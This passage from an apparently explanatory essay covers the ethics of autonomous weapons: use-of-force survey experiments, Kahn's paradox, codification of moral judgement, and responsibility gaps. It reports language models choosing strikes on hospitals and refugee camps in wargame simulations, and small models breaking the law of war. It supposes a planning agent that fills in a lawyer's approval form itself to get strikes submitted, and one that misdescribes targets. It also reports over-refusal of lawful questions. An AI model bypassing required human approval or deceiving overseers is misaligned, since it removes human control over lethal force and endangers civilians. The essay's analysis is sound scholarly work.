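The 30 additional wrongful strikes don't prove that the army should have kept its old weapons. The error rate would be the same whether the other additional strikes destroyed guns that would have killed hundreds of townspeople or hit minor targets that the army had never thought worth the risk to a pilot.

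### Do people use force more readily when only a machine is at risk?

In 2016 the Washington think tank CNAS tested this with a survey experiment, described in *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*. It asked 259 Americans about a territorial dispute. Half read about drones and half about crewed aircraft.

- **Sending aircraft:** Almost 52% would send drones into the disputed area, despite a 50% chance of losing them. The study puts support for sending crewed aircraft 10% lower. But it also calls the 27-point gap on the next question "much smaller", so the real difference was probably larger.
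- **Shooting down an intruder:** 72% would shoot down a foreign drone, and 45% a foreign aircraft with a crew.
- **Retaliating:** If the other country shot down one of their own drones, 23% would shoot down the next aircraft it sent. If it shot down a crewed aircraft, 64% would.

The 656 people with more military expertise gave broadly similar answers. Among 263 Indians, drones increased support for sending aircraft, but the other two differences were not statistically significant. The American and Indian public samples came from an online labour marketplace and were not representative of either population.

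Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, gave Americans a news story about a planned attack on al-Qaeda camps in Yemen. Each person read a randomly assigned version that mentioned drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers. In a representative sample of 1,000 people and an online sample of 1,202, support was highest for drones and lowest for ground troops. Walsh and Schulzke judged the increase in support too small to make the United States go to war much more often. In another experiment that included non-violent options, respondents preferred to try those first. People also cared more about civilian deaths when no American was in danger, which may partly offset the temptation to use force.

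Even the modest effect may come from what respondents assumed about the conflict. Leaders may choose drones for conflicts that would be especially dangerous for ground troops, so someone who reads about drones may imagine a more dangerous conflict. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, ran three experiments in which respondents believed that the weather had determined the choice of weapon. Support for the attack was then no higher with drones than with ground troops.

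Leaders can ignore public opinion, so officials' own behavior also matters. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2018) had national security professionals play nearly identical crises, some with drones and some with crewed aircraft. Those with drones used force more often, but their crises escalated less. In a survey from *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg's later book expanding on this research, officers were five times more likely to shoot down an Iranian-made drone than an equally threatening crewed jet.

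The book also discusses a 1960 incident in which the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane and captured its pilot, Gary Powers. The dispute led to the cancellation of a summit between the two countries' leaders. Lin-Greenberg says in *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025) that the summit would very likely have gone ahead if the plane had been a drone.

Alnajar, who reviewed the book, objects that it doesn't establish whether more frequent but milder clashes mean more or less violence overall. If drones tripled the number of clashes and halved the deaths in each, total deaths would rise by half. The war games involved only 28 professionals, too few to estimate these figures reliably. They still give some reason to expect more frequent use of force, even if the public is less easily tempted to support it than critics fear.

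### Is it always bad to make force easier?

Lin and colleagues point out that the objection also seems to count against better battlefield medicine, which reduces an army's own losses in war and which nobody wants armies to give up. However, a critic can accept that making force easier to use is only one reason against a technology, and that the technology's benefits can outweigh it. Battlefield medicine saves many wounded soldiers and probably tempts few leaders into war, while a robot army might tempt them much more.

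Wood doubts that fear of casualties restrains leaders much. The United States could conquer several Caribbean countries with hardly any losses, but doesn't. Russia has lost vast numbers of soldiers in Ukraine and has kept fighting.

Wood also argues that some wars ought to be easier to start. In 1994 the organisers of the Rwandan genocide and their followers murdered at least 500,000 people in about 100 days. Bill Clinton, then the American president, later estimated that intervention could have saved 300,000 of them. Wood blames the failure to act on the deaths of 19 American servicemen in Somalia a year earlier. Autonomous weapons might have allowed an intervention without such losses, although they would have had to distinguish killers with simple weapons from their victims.

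These two arguments conflict. If 19 deaths were enough to keep the United States out of Rwanda, fear of casualties is a powerful restraint, and removing it would make unjust wars easier too. If leaders hardly care about casualties, robots would have done little for Rwanda. Wood expects almost all the additional wars to be humanitarian interventions, but gives little reason to think governments would be so selective.

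### Kahn's paradox

Some critics object to riskless killing even if it doesn't lead to more killing. The legal scholar Paul Kahn explained why in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002). Most soldiers are not criminals, and many are conscripts who bear no guilt for their government's war. On Kahn's view, they may kill one another in self-defence because each threatens the other. An army should protect its own soldiers, but if it protects them completely, the enemy no longer threatens them and the army loses this justification for killing. It would then need a justification closer to that of the police, who must show that a particular person is guilty or dangerous.

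The main weakness of this argument is that people may also kill in defence of others. If an enemy crew is shelling a town, a drone pilot may kill them to save the residents, even though the crew can't reach the pilot. The crew would be no better off if the pilot took a risk first. Olsthoorn discusses the writer Robert Graves, who decided not to shoot an enemy soldier he saw bathing during the First World War. The political scientist Yvonne Chiu calls such reluctance a category mistake, since war does not have to give both sides an equal chance. Still, Kahn's argument is a useful warning about attacks on fighters who no longer threaten anyone, because an army in no danger can't justify killing them as self-defence.

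### When soldiers refuse and machines obey

Rulers have usually needed many people's help to use force against their own population. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. In 1991 a Soviet special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament for coup leaders, and the coup collapsed. With enough autonomous robots, a small group might need only technicians and a few loyal commanders to do the same.

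Refusal is an unreliable protection. The Chinese government imprisoned Xu and sent other officers, whose troops killed hundreds of people, possibly more. In Rwanda, the organisers of the genocide found plenty of people willing to kill.

Defenders of robots reply that machines won't loot or take revenge on their own initiative, as soldiers sometimes do, but the worry here is about wrongs that rulers order. Obedient robots would probably reduce misconduct in an army whose leaders want it to obey the law, but they would be dangerous under leaders who want to attack their own people.

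Engineers could program robots not to carry out certain orders. Lin and colleagues imagine a commander who orders a robot to attack a house full of insurgents. The robot detects children through the walls and does not attack. Such a restriction might prevent a tragic mistake by a decent commander, but a dictator's engineers could remove it before sending the robot against protesters, whereas they could not reprogram a human soldier's conscience.

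### What autonomy adds to remote control

Many of these arguments apply to any weapon that people control from a safe distance. The table separates what remote control already does from what autonomy would add.

| Matter | Remote control | What autonomy would add |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers' lives | Protects operators who are far away | Could protect operators who now work near the front |
| Psychological harm | Crews still choose targets and watch people die | Fewer people would do so, though supervisors might still suffer |
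| Leaders' fear of losing soldiers | Already much weaker | Little |
| Number of attacks | Depends on how many pilots there are | One person could launch many attacks |
| Kahn's paradox | Applies to distant operators | Little |
| Refusal to obey | Each pilot can refuse | Few people would be left who could refuse |

Autonomy would make force easier to use, mainly because it would take fewer people. An outnumbered country could defend itself with the few pilots it has, but an aggressive one could carry out 5,000 strikes with only enough pilots for 1,000. Better recognition software would not solve this problem, but governments could limit how many autonomous weapons an army may use and what it may attack with them.

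## Can a machine make the judgements that using force requires?

Even when a government limits where its autonomous weapons may go and what they may attack there, the weapons still have to make some judgements. Suppose a drone searching a mountain valley for fighters finds a man holding something long and thin. It has to recognise an object, which could be a rifle or a stick. If it is a rifle, the drone has to read the situation, because the man may be a shepherd guarding his flock, a fighter on his way to an ambush, or a fighter about to surrender. If he is a fighter and two children are beside him, the drone also has to weigh values and decide whether killing him is worth the risk to the children.

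Recognition errors are the easiest to count, and even a low rate can put more civilians than fighters on a target list. But software that recognised every rifle correctly could still kill a shepherd who carries one. Sparrow points out that in many places where wars happen, men carry weapons as a matter of honour. An old tank may stand in a playground for children to climb on, and a foreign warship may only be passing through. A badly wounded soldier lying in the grass is no longer a lawful target, but looks much like a soldier lying in ambush. Armies could agree that soldiers who surrender will switch on a radio beacon, but an unconscious soldier couldn't do that.

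Weighing values depends on even more facts that a camera can't show. Suppose an attack on a bridge would probably kill six refugees. If enemy tanks will cross it within the hour and shell a city, six deaths may not be excessive. They probably would be excessive if the tanks were a week away, or if engineers could block the road beyond the bridge that night. The drone's picture is the same in each case.

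### Sharkey's argument

In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics, argues that robots can't read situations or weigh values well enough to be given lethal authority, and calls for a worldwide ban on autonomous lethal targeting. One of his examples is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database, and dives onto the radar if it isn't a friendly one. The Harpy can't tell whether the radar is part of an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a school.

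Sharkey thought robots lacked three things they would need to respect distinction:

1. Their sensors could show that something was a human being, but not much more.
2. Programmers had no definition of a civilian that they could translate into code. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and a later protocol defines civilians only as people who are not combatants.
3. Even with good sensors and a definition, robots would lack the common sense to work out what people on a battlefield were doing. Sharkey suspected that doing this as well as a human might require more computation than any machine could manage, though he admitted that he couldn't rule out a surprise.

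Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) similarly argues that a soldier has to understand a person's intentions to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, and that no robot could do this.

But soldiers can't see intentions either. They infer them from how a person moves, what is happening nearby, and what they would do in that person's place. Having felt fear probably helps a soldier recognise it, but software might recognise it in another way. Only tests can show whether it does so reliably, and a judgement from 2012 is weak evidence about software in 2026. Sharkey's point about definitions is the most outdated, because language models can now answer most multiple-choice questions about the law on civilians correctly, although nobody has given them a definition of a civilian in code.

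Sharkey's argument about proportionality has lasted better. He separates the easy problem of choosing the weapon and aim that will do least harm from the hard problem of deciding whether to attack at all. The US military already had software called "bugsplat" for the easy problem. If a target is near a school with 200 children in it, such software might find a bomb that kills 50 of them instead of all 200.

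Part of the hard problem is prediction. Sharkey asks whether a strike will help the army or harm it by turning local people against it, and software might one day forecast this better than a colonel. But suppose everyone agrees that the strike will kill 50 children and shorten the battle by two days. Someone still has to judge whether 50 deaths are too many, and no further fact about the battlefield will settle that. In Arkin's ethical governor, the people who filled in the table of acceptable harm made this judgement.

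### Can anyone write moral judgement down as rules?

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser offered a more general argument in 2015. They wanted an objection that better technology could not remove. The legal scholar John Danaher sets it out in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015):

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if someone can codify moral judgement, meaning reduce it to a complete list of principles.
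2. Nobody can codify moral judgement.
3. Therefore an autonomous weapon can't exercise moral judgement.

The main support for the second premise is the philosopher John McDowell's 1979 argument that however carefully someone wrote a moral code, "cases would inevitably turn up" in which applying it mechanically seemed wrong. For example, a programmer might write the rule "never fire at someone whose hands are raised". But a fighter could raise his hands to throw a grenade, so the programmer adds an exception for people holding objects. Then a man surrenders while holding a white cloth or his baby, and the exception needs an exception of its own. Each further fix has the same problem. A person who knows when to stop applying the rule is already using the judgement that the rule was meant to replace. Jonathan Dancy goes further, holding that moral judgement doesn't rest on general principles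 at all.

Legal rules raise a similar problem. In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman identifies three difficulties for a machine meant to follow the laws of war: the rules are of different kinds, the meaning of their words varies, and applying them can require reasoning about everything one knows. A programmer could not, for example, look up a fixed value for "excessive".

Danaher mainly objects to the first premise, because engineers can have a machine infer principles from a large set of sample cases instead of writing them out. This method was only partly realized in 2015, but it is now the usual way to build software that might make such judgements, so the argument should be reconsidered.

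The argument seems to rely on two meanings of "codify". If codifying means writing principles that people can state and read, McDowell's claim is plausible, but software that learns from examples doesn't need such principles, so the first premise is false. If it means putting judgement into any form a computer can run, including billions of numbers that nobody can interpret, the first premise is true, but McDowell's reasoning doesn't support the second, because he was writing about rules that a person might draw up. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could instead rely on other claims that Danaher reports, such as that moral judgement requires consciousness or practical wisdom, and that no computer could have either. Those claims may be true, but they are much more controversial than the claim that no rulebook is complete.

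Learning from examples has its own problems. Suppose an army trains software on 10,000 past strikes. If the examples record what commanders did, the software will learn to imitate them, including their tolerance for dead civilians. If military lawyers label each strike as proportionate or not, the software will learn the lawyers' opinions, and the lawyers may disagree about the cases that matter most. A weaker form of McDowell's point also applies, because the next war may involve something morally important that was absent from all 10,000 strikes. Human officers learn from a limited number of cases too, but they can recognise that a new case is unlike the old ones and ask someone.

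People can also read a written rule before a battle and object to it, but they have to test a learned judgement because they can't read it in the same way. Christen and colleagues expected a robot's behaviour to be harder to assess if its software could learn. An army that gives up written rules to escape the codification argument therefore relies much more on its tests.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also considered machines that lack moral judgement but make fewer mistakes than humans. They distinguished mistakes about the facts, mistakes of moral judgement, and mistakes in carrying out a decision, such as reacting too late. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who attacks the wrong target 20% of the time because of poor information and slow reactions, and a machine without moral judgement that does so only 5% of the time. It is hard to justify the soldier's additional mistakes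 to the people he would kill by saying that his moral judgement was better. The three philosophers conceded some of this, and relied mainly on the claim that those who kill in war must act for the right reasons.

### Language models in command of a war

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Toby Drinkall, a researcher at the University of Oxford, tested how language models choose targets. The study used 90 simulations of an aerial crisis, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, six copies of one model played six invented countries for 14 turns. The crisis was the same each time except for its location, which was the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

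On each turn, every country chose three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. The list included five strikes on military targets, such as an airbase, five on "dual-use" targets that serve both civilians and armies, such as a bridge or power station, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall gave each dual-use and civilian strike an expected number of civilian deaths, from five for a bridge to 221 for a residential area, based on three real attacks from the past ten years.

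| Model | Share of simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Expected deaths per dual-use or civilian strike, early turns | The same, late turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

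The list identified each target, so these strikes were not recognition errors. The models treated hospitals differently from airbases, mostly avoiding civilian targets but sometimes attacking them. Six countries choosing three actions on each of 14 turns make 252 choices. Random choices would have included about 42 civilian strikes, but even the worst model made fewer than four.

When a model made civilian strikes in a simulation, it seldom made only one. For each model, dividing the average number of civilian strikes by the share of simulations that had any gives about five per affected simulation. Expected deaths per strike also rose as the crisis went on. A short test of only a model's first decision could miss both patterns, and an officer who had seen a model behave well for several days might misjudge what it would do next.

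The results are weaker evidence about whether people would do better, because Drinkall had no human players for comparison. Half of the options were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression. The differences between the models are also less certain than they appear in the table. For the number of civilian strikes, only the gap between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 was statistically significant. The models were off-the-shelf versions playing whole countries, whereas an army would probably adapt a model before using it. Scale AI, for example, built a planning tool called Defense LLaMA on an earlier version of Meta's model.

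*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on 136 harder scenarios, built from real conflicts since 1945 with the names of countries and places removed. Some involved human shields or a military target beside a protected building, and experts in military law annotated every scenario. The larger commercial models mostly kept within the law, but small models designed to run on battlefield devices broke it in nearly 70% of cases. Compressing a model to fit on a small computer made its decisions much worse, as did removing information from the scenario. Asking models to reason step by step before answering reduced violations.

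This creates a problem for the argument from jamming. A drone that has lost its radio link can't use a large model in a distant data centre, so it has to rely on whatever runs on board. Its software is therefore likely to judge badly in the situation where an army has the most reason to let it judge for itself. Better chips will narrow the gap between onboard and data-centre models, but step-by-step reasoning also takes time and may be too slow for a ship's gun.

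Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026, which are far more capable than GPT-4o and may read situations much better. We therefore can't infer much from the results about the limits of machines in general. But they are good evidence that armies should test their chosen model over many turns, on the hardware they plan to use.

### Knowing a rule and keeping it

A more capable model will not necessarily comply with the rules it knows. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American military documents about the law of war, the rules of engagement and professional ethics. Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o did best, with 95.4%. GPT-5 Mini scored 94.3%, Claude 4.5 Haiku 93.1%, and Mistral 7B, a small open model, 81.1%. Most of the models tested were small or older, and all did far better than guessing among three options.

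GPT-4o therefore did about as well as any model on the test of the rules, yet it struck civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. The two studies differ in many ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison. One possible explanation is that stating a rule when asked is a different task from following it while pursuing another goal.

One question shows how little the scores tell us about whether a model can weigh values. It describes an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage, and the model has to pick the main constraint on the attack. The correct answer restates the rule of proportionality and adds that the attackers must take feasible precautions. A model can choose this answer without judging whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

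Many weapons run simple programs that cannot look for ways around a rule. The difference between knowing a rule and following it matters more for software agents that plan operations. These agents have no weapons or bodies, but they can take many steps towards a goal.

Suppose a planning agent can't submit a strike until a lawyer has completed a form. If its developers trained it only to get strikes submitted, it might complete the form itself. Making it better at planning would not prevent this and could help it find ways to bypass the lawyer.

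Engineers can reduce the danger by putting the restriction where the agent can't change it, for example in a separate device that releases the weapon only after receiving a code from the lawyer. This works for restrictions that a simple device can check, but such a device can't check whether the agent described the target honestly to the lawyer.

### Giving the machine less to judge

Militaries can use autonomous weapons without trusting them to weigh values if people do that beforehand. Sparrow thinks this may be possible in a carefully defined "kill box", such as an area of open sea during a naval war, where destroying any military object would be justified. The machine then only has to recognise objects and detect whether civilians are present. Amanda Sharkey similarly thinks it is more responsible to keep robots of any kind out of situations that demand moral competence than to keep trying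 to build that competence into them.

The judgement made beforehand can go out of date. A ship inside the box may lose its guns and start to sink, leaving its sailors trying only to stay afloat. Sparrow doubts that drawing a boundary makes it any easier for a machine to notice this.

A different proposal is to let machines veto attacks but never order them. A person would decide to attack, and software could stop the attack if it detected, say, children in the building. Arkin's governor could be used in this way, with an officer replacing the software that proposes attacks. Arkin also designed a function he called "guilt", which can only take away the robot's authority to fire. As Sharkey describes it, the software keeps a single number, which rises whenever people report that the robot has violated an ethical rule. When the number passes a limit, the robot can no longer fire. Sharkey compares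 this to a thermostat and suggests calling it a "weapons disabler". That name is more accurate, but the function could still be useful, even though it can't prevent the violations that trigger it.

There are two good reasons to trust machines more with holding fire than with firing. First, doing harm seems harder to justify than allowing it, although philosophers dispute this. Second, an army that wrongly holds fire can often attack later, but it can't undo a death.

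The second reason depends on having a later chance to act. If a gun is shelling a market, or a missile is two seconds from a ship, holding fire is as irreversible as firing. Suppose, as an invented example, that officers approve 1,000 strikes, of which 30 are wrongful and would each kill four civilians. Software blocks 20 of those 30, which saves 80 people, but it also blocks 50 of the 970 justified strikes. If each justified strike would have saved one life, the vetoes save 80 people and lead to 50 deaths. If each would have saved two, the vetoes lead to 100 deaths, so more people die with the software than without it.

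Mistaken vetoes are plausible. Johns and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3 8B refused some lawful questions about when soldiers may fire, apparently because words such as "engage" set off their safety filters. Refusals were rare overall but tended to occur where the stakes were high. An enemy could also cause vetoes deliberately, for example by putting up hospital signs after learning that a drone will not fire near them.

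Many of these drawbacks disappear if the veto isn't final. The software could stop the attack, show the officer what it detected, and let the officer confirm or cancel the order. A mistaken veto would then delay the attack by a few seconds in most cases. This arrangement works least well when seconds matter, and it works only if officers don't come to treat the lack of a veto as permission to attack.

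Some designers want the machine to ask for help when it is unsure. Sparrow objects that recognising a difficult moral question takes as much moral judgement as answering it, so a machine that can't answer such questions can't recognise them either. This seems too strong. A trainee doctor who can't diagnose a rash may still be able to tell that it isn't one of the ten she has studied. Software can similarly detect that a scene is unlike its training examples and pass it to a person. But Sparrow is right about cases where the software is confident and wrong, such as when it mistakes a funeral for a meeting of fighters, because it then won't ask for help.

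### What better performance could settle

When a machine identifies an object, its answer can be checked against a fact, such as whether the object was a rifle. The same is largely true when it reads a situation, although the fact may be harder to discover. Investigators can sometimes find out afterwards that a man was guarding sheep, for example, or that he was about to surrender. If machines did better than well-equipped soldiers on thousands of such cases, including unfamiliar ones and ones where an enemy was trying to deceive them, this part of Sharkey's argument would fail. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins accept in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that sufficiently sophisticated AI would answer technical objections of this kind.

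There is no answer sheet for weighing values, so the best available test might be to compare the machine with people. Suppose experienced military lawyers judge 500 possible attacks separately, and any two of them agree on 75%. A machine that agreed with each lawyer on 75% of the attacks would be hard to tell apart from another lawyer, which would be strong evidence against the claim that machines can't make such judgements at all. The test would also be useful in extreme cases, such as killing 200 children to destroy one truck, where nearly everyone agrees and a machine that disagreed would be plainly unfit.

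Where the lawyers disagree, the test would show only that the machine's answers fall within the range of theirs. Two machines could both pass even if one allowed ten civilian deaths for a target and the other allowed only three. A government choosing which to buy would be deciding how much risk to impose on civilians, even if it didn't realise it. High scores also wouldn't settle whether understanding matters for its own sake. Skerker and colleagues think a machine can't understand the value of a human life, because it has no projects of its own and no sense that it will die. If that is an objection to letting it kill, it applies even to a machine that always agrees with the lawyers.

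## Who is responsible when an autonomous robot does wrong?

If a military lawyer wrongly approves an attack, investigators can question the lawyer and a court may punish them. Nobody can question or punish software, even if it judges attacks as well as lawyers do. If an autonomous weapon does wrongful harm and the people who built and launched it weren't at fault, there may be a responsibility gap, meaning that it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for the harm.

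### Machines that go on learning

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave the problem its name. On this account, people are responsible for a result only if they controlled it, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. With ordinary machines, someone usually had that control. If you burn down your house while using a candle normally, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is.

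Machines that learn during use don't fit this pattern. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings after leaving the factory. Some machines learn by trial and error, so they can't improve without making mistakes.

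Matthias admits in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. The argument is also weaker for weapons that stop learning before launch. Engineers can test the finished software on thousands of scenes and estimate how often it goes wrong. Matthias replies that such statistics can't rule out any particular error. That is true, but people often take responsibility for statistical risks. A surgeon who knows that 3% of patients die during an operation can't say which ones will, but must still be able to justify operating.

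### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, used the idea of a gap to argue against autonomous weapons. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by advanced artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not mistaken them for a threat. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a person had done this, it would be a war crime. The argument runs roughly as follows:

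1. In a just war, it must be possible to hold someone responsible for each death.
2. The programmers are not responsible, because the weapon can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged.
3. The commander is not responsible, because orders influence the weapon's choices but don't determine them.
4. The machine is not responsible, because no one can punish it.
5. Therefore no one is responsible for the deaths that the weapon chooses to cause.
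6. Therefore it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow meant this to apply to weapons with something like goals of their own, and thought the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons. Simpson and Müller suggest drawing the line where a system can choose its own goals. A drone that compares camera images with learned patterns is well short of that line, even if nobody can predict exactly what it will hit.

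### Must someone answer for every death?

Sparrow defends the first premise mainly by appealing to respect. He argues that an army treats enemy soldiers "like vermin" if nobody can answer for killing them. Their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Prosecutors also need someone to charge, or the laws of war will deter no one. Sparrow accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody responsible, and objects only to weapons that typically do.

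In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) points out that philosophers disagree about what makes killing permissible. Some look at the killer's intentions, while others ask whether the person killed had become liable to attack, for example by threatening someone unjustly. Suppose a six-year-old girl picks up a gun and shoots a man who is about to murder her family. She is too young to be responsible, and perhaps nobody else is either, but the man has not been wronged. The premise that someone must be responsible for a killing therefore seems too strong for justified killings, though it is more convincing for wrongful ones, where the victims have a complaint and need someone to address it to.

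Even when deaths are wrongful, a responsibility gap may not be enough to rule out a weapon. Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill 30 civilians and someone would be to blame for each death, while robots would wrongly kill 12 and no one would be to blame. If the army has to send the soldiers, 18 more people will die so that someone can be blamed. Sparrow could reply that an army with no one to punish will grow careless, and its robots will soon wrongly kill 40 people instead of 12. This worry is serious, but it is a prediction about how armies will behave, and it better supports a reason against the robots that can be outweighed than an absolute rule.

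### Programmers and the machine itself

Sparrow accepts that negligent programmers are responsible. If programmers have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever uses it anyway. In other cases, Sparrow compares programmers to parents, who aren't responsible for what their children do after leaving home. The comparison is weak. Unlike parents, programmers can design a weapon to kill, choose everything it learns from, and test it before deciding whether to release it. Those who do will often have had a chance to prevent the harm.

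The fourth premise is stronger. Someone could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but Sparrow thinks none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that people could take seriously. If we later found out it was innocent, we would have to feel that we had wronged it. A robot like that would matter morally as a soldier does, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would no longer spare anyone. A drone with a camera and a small computer is not such a robot, whether or not one is possible.

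### What a commander controls

The third premise matters most. Sparrow concedes that an officer who orders long-range artillery fire is responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place, because the officer accepted that risk. But Sparrow argues that an autonomous weapon is different because it chooses its targets. He thinks it would be unfair to blame the officer for the weapon's choices, but also unfair to the victims to blame no one.

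Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, replies with a definition of control. A commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not happen without that order. Suppose a commander sends a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and the drone bombs soldiers who are surrendering. The commander controlled whether there was a drone over the region that might bomb someone, but not whether it bombed those soldiers, because in a similar situation it might have attacked someone else or nobody.

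Himmelreich thinks that controlling this risk is enough to meet the control condition for responsibility. Himmelreich gives the example of a killer who operates a machine that randomly kills one of two captives. The killer doesn't control which of them dies, but that is obviously no excuse. Responsibility doesn't require bad intentions either. If a mountain rescue leader sends rangers on a dangerous mission and one of them dies, the leader has to answer for the decision, even if it was a good one.

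Himmelreich separates being answerable, which means owing people an explanation and perhaps an apology, from being blameworthy. A commander is blameworthy only if the decision was reckless, negligent or otherwise wrong. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that people can also blame the commander in Sparrow's example, who chose to activate the weapon and could foresee that it might make errors. This seems too broad, because activating a weapon is not always wrong when errors are foreseeable. A commander who relied on false test results might have made a reasonable decision, in which case the testers would be to blame.

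Suppose two commanders launch identical drones after identical checks. One drone destroys a gun, and the other kills a family. If commanders are responsible only for the risk they take, these two are equally responsible. Many people would say the second commander is also responsible for the family's deaths. Himmelreich resists this view. The problem is hardly specific to robots. Two drunk drivers may be equally reckless although only one hits a child, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether that driver is more to blame.

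Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can decide to kill but are too immature to be fully responsible for it. Simpson and Müller think this comparison supports the opposite conclusion, that someone else is responsible. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that began in Uganda, abducted children and forced them to fight. Its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children carried out. Giving a deadly weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it is at least negligent, and so is giving a robot authority that it can't exercise competently.

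A junior officer who was ordered to launch a drone may have had little choice, in which case most of the responsibility belongs further up the chain of command. Some philosophers have proposed that a senior person could agree in advance to answer for whatever an army's robots do. Holding that person responsible would then be less unfair, because they accepted the role knowing the risk. But the role could become a formality, in which a general apologises but the army changes nothing.

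### Failures that nobody should have prevented

Simpson and Müller approach the problem through engineering. They use "tolerance level" to mean how reliable a system must be. For a bridge, a public official checks the design, engineers build it to the standard, and drivers obey the weight limit. If someone drives a seven-ton truck over a five-ton bridge, the driver is responsible for the collapse. If the concrete contains too much sand, the engineers are responsible. But if the bridge falls after a once-in-300-years rain, there may be no one to blame, because building it to survive such rain would have wasted money that other people needed more.

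The same division of duties would apply to armed robots. Governments would set the tolerance level and license the weapons, engineers would build weapons that met that level, and commanders would use them only in the permitted conditions. Anyone who failed in these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. Simpson and Müller accept that no one would be to blame for some deaths. If the best achievable robot attacked one civilian for every 100 combatants, using it might be permissible, and nobody would be to blame for the attack on that civilian.

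According to one argument, autonomous robots may be used in war if they put civilians at less risk than an army of humans would, and if that risk is as low as technology allows. A similar case is building a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam creates a new danger because it could burst, but the villagers are still better off if they are less likely to drown than before.

This answers Sparrow if armies meet the conditions, but there are reasons to doubt they would. The comparison with the dam depends on the villagers' total risk, and an army with cheap robots may raise civilians' total risk by carrying out many more attacks. The villagers also live under the government that built the dam, whereas the civilians at risk from a robot usually have no say over the government that sets the robot's tolerance level.

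It may also be hard to tell whether a weapon meets the standard. Simpson and Müller note that one patient's hallucinations don't show whether a malaria drug is unacceptably dangerous, because that depends on how many other patients have them. Suppose the standard allows one wrongful attack in 100, and a new weapon makes two in its first 100. If errors were independent, a weapon that exactly met the standard would make two or more wrongful attacks in 100 about 26% of the time. Investigators would need records of many more attacks, and the army that holds those records has reasons not to share them.

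### Could a gap be a good thing?

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap when we face a tragic choice, where every option means failing a real obligation. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients must fail one of them. The doctor may feel guilty for years and face unfair blame from others. A machine could make the choice without suffering over it, as long as people accept that nobody has to bear the blame for the outcome.

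One objection is that whoever hands over the decision remains responsible for the result. If hospital managers let software divide their budget and it does so badly, they can't excuse themselves by blaming the software. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate can be fully justified even when the choice that follows is tragic. But Danaher accepts that companies and officials might use machines to hide their responsibility, so people should openly discuss beforehand whether the choice is really tragic and whether the machine is reliable.

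The argument fits some security robots. If a rescue robot can reach only one of two trapped people, or an air-defence battery has one interceptor left and missiles are heading for two towns, someone will probably die whatever happens. But most attacks aren't like this, because the commander can usually decide not to attack. If software recommends killing six refugees to destroy a bridge, the commander still has to justify attacking the bridge at all.

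### Blame, guilt, compensation and the state

"Who is responsible?" can be a question about moral blame, criminal guilt, compensation or the responsibility of a state. The answers can differ. A driver whose brakes fail without warning may be neither blameworthy nor guilty, but the driver's insurer may still have to pay the person the car hit.

**Moral blame** requires that someone did wrong, for example by taking an unreasonable risk. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* adds a related problem from the work of Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, that perhaps nobody was aware, capable or motivated enough to prevent the harm.

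*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which is about people who work with robot swarms in emergencies, treats this as a separate gap from the lack of anyone to blame afterwards.

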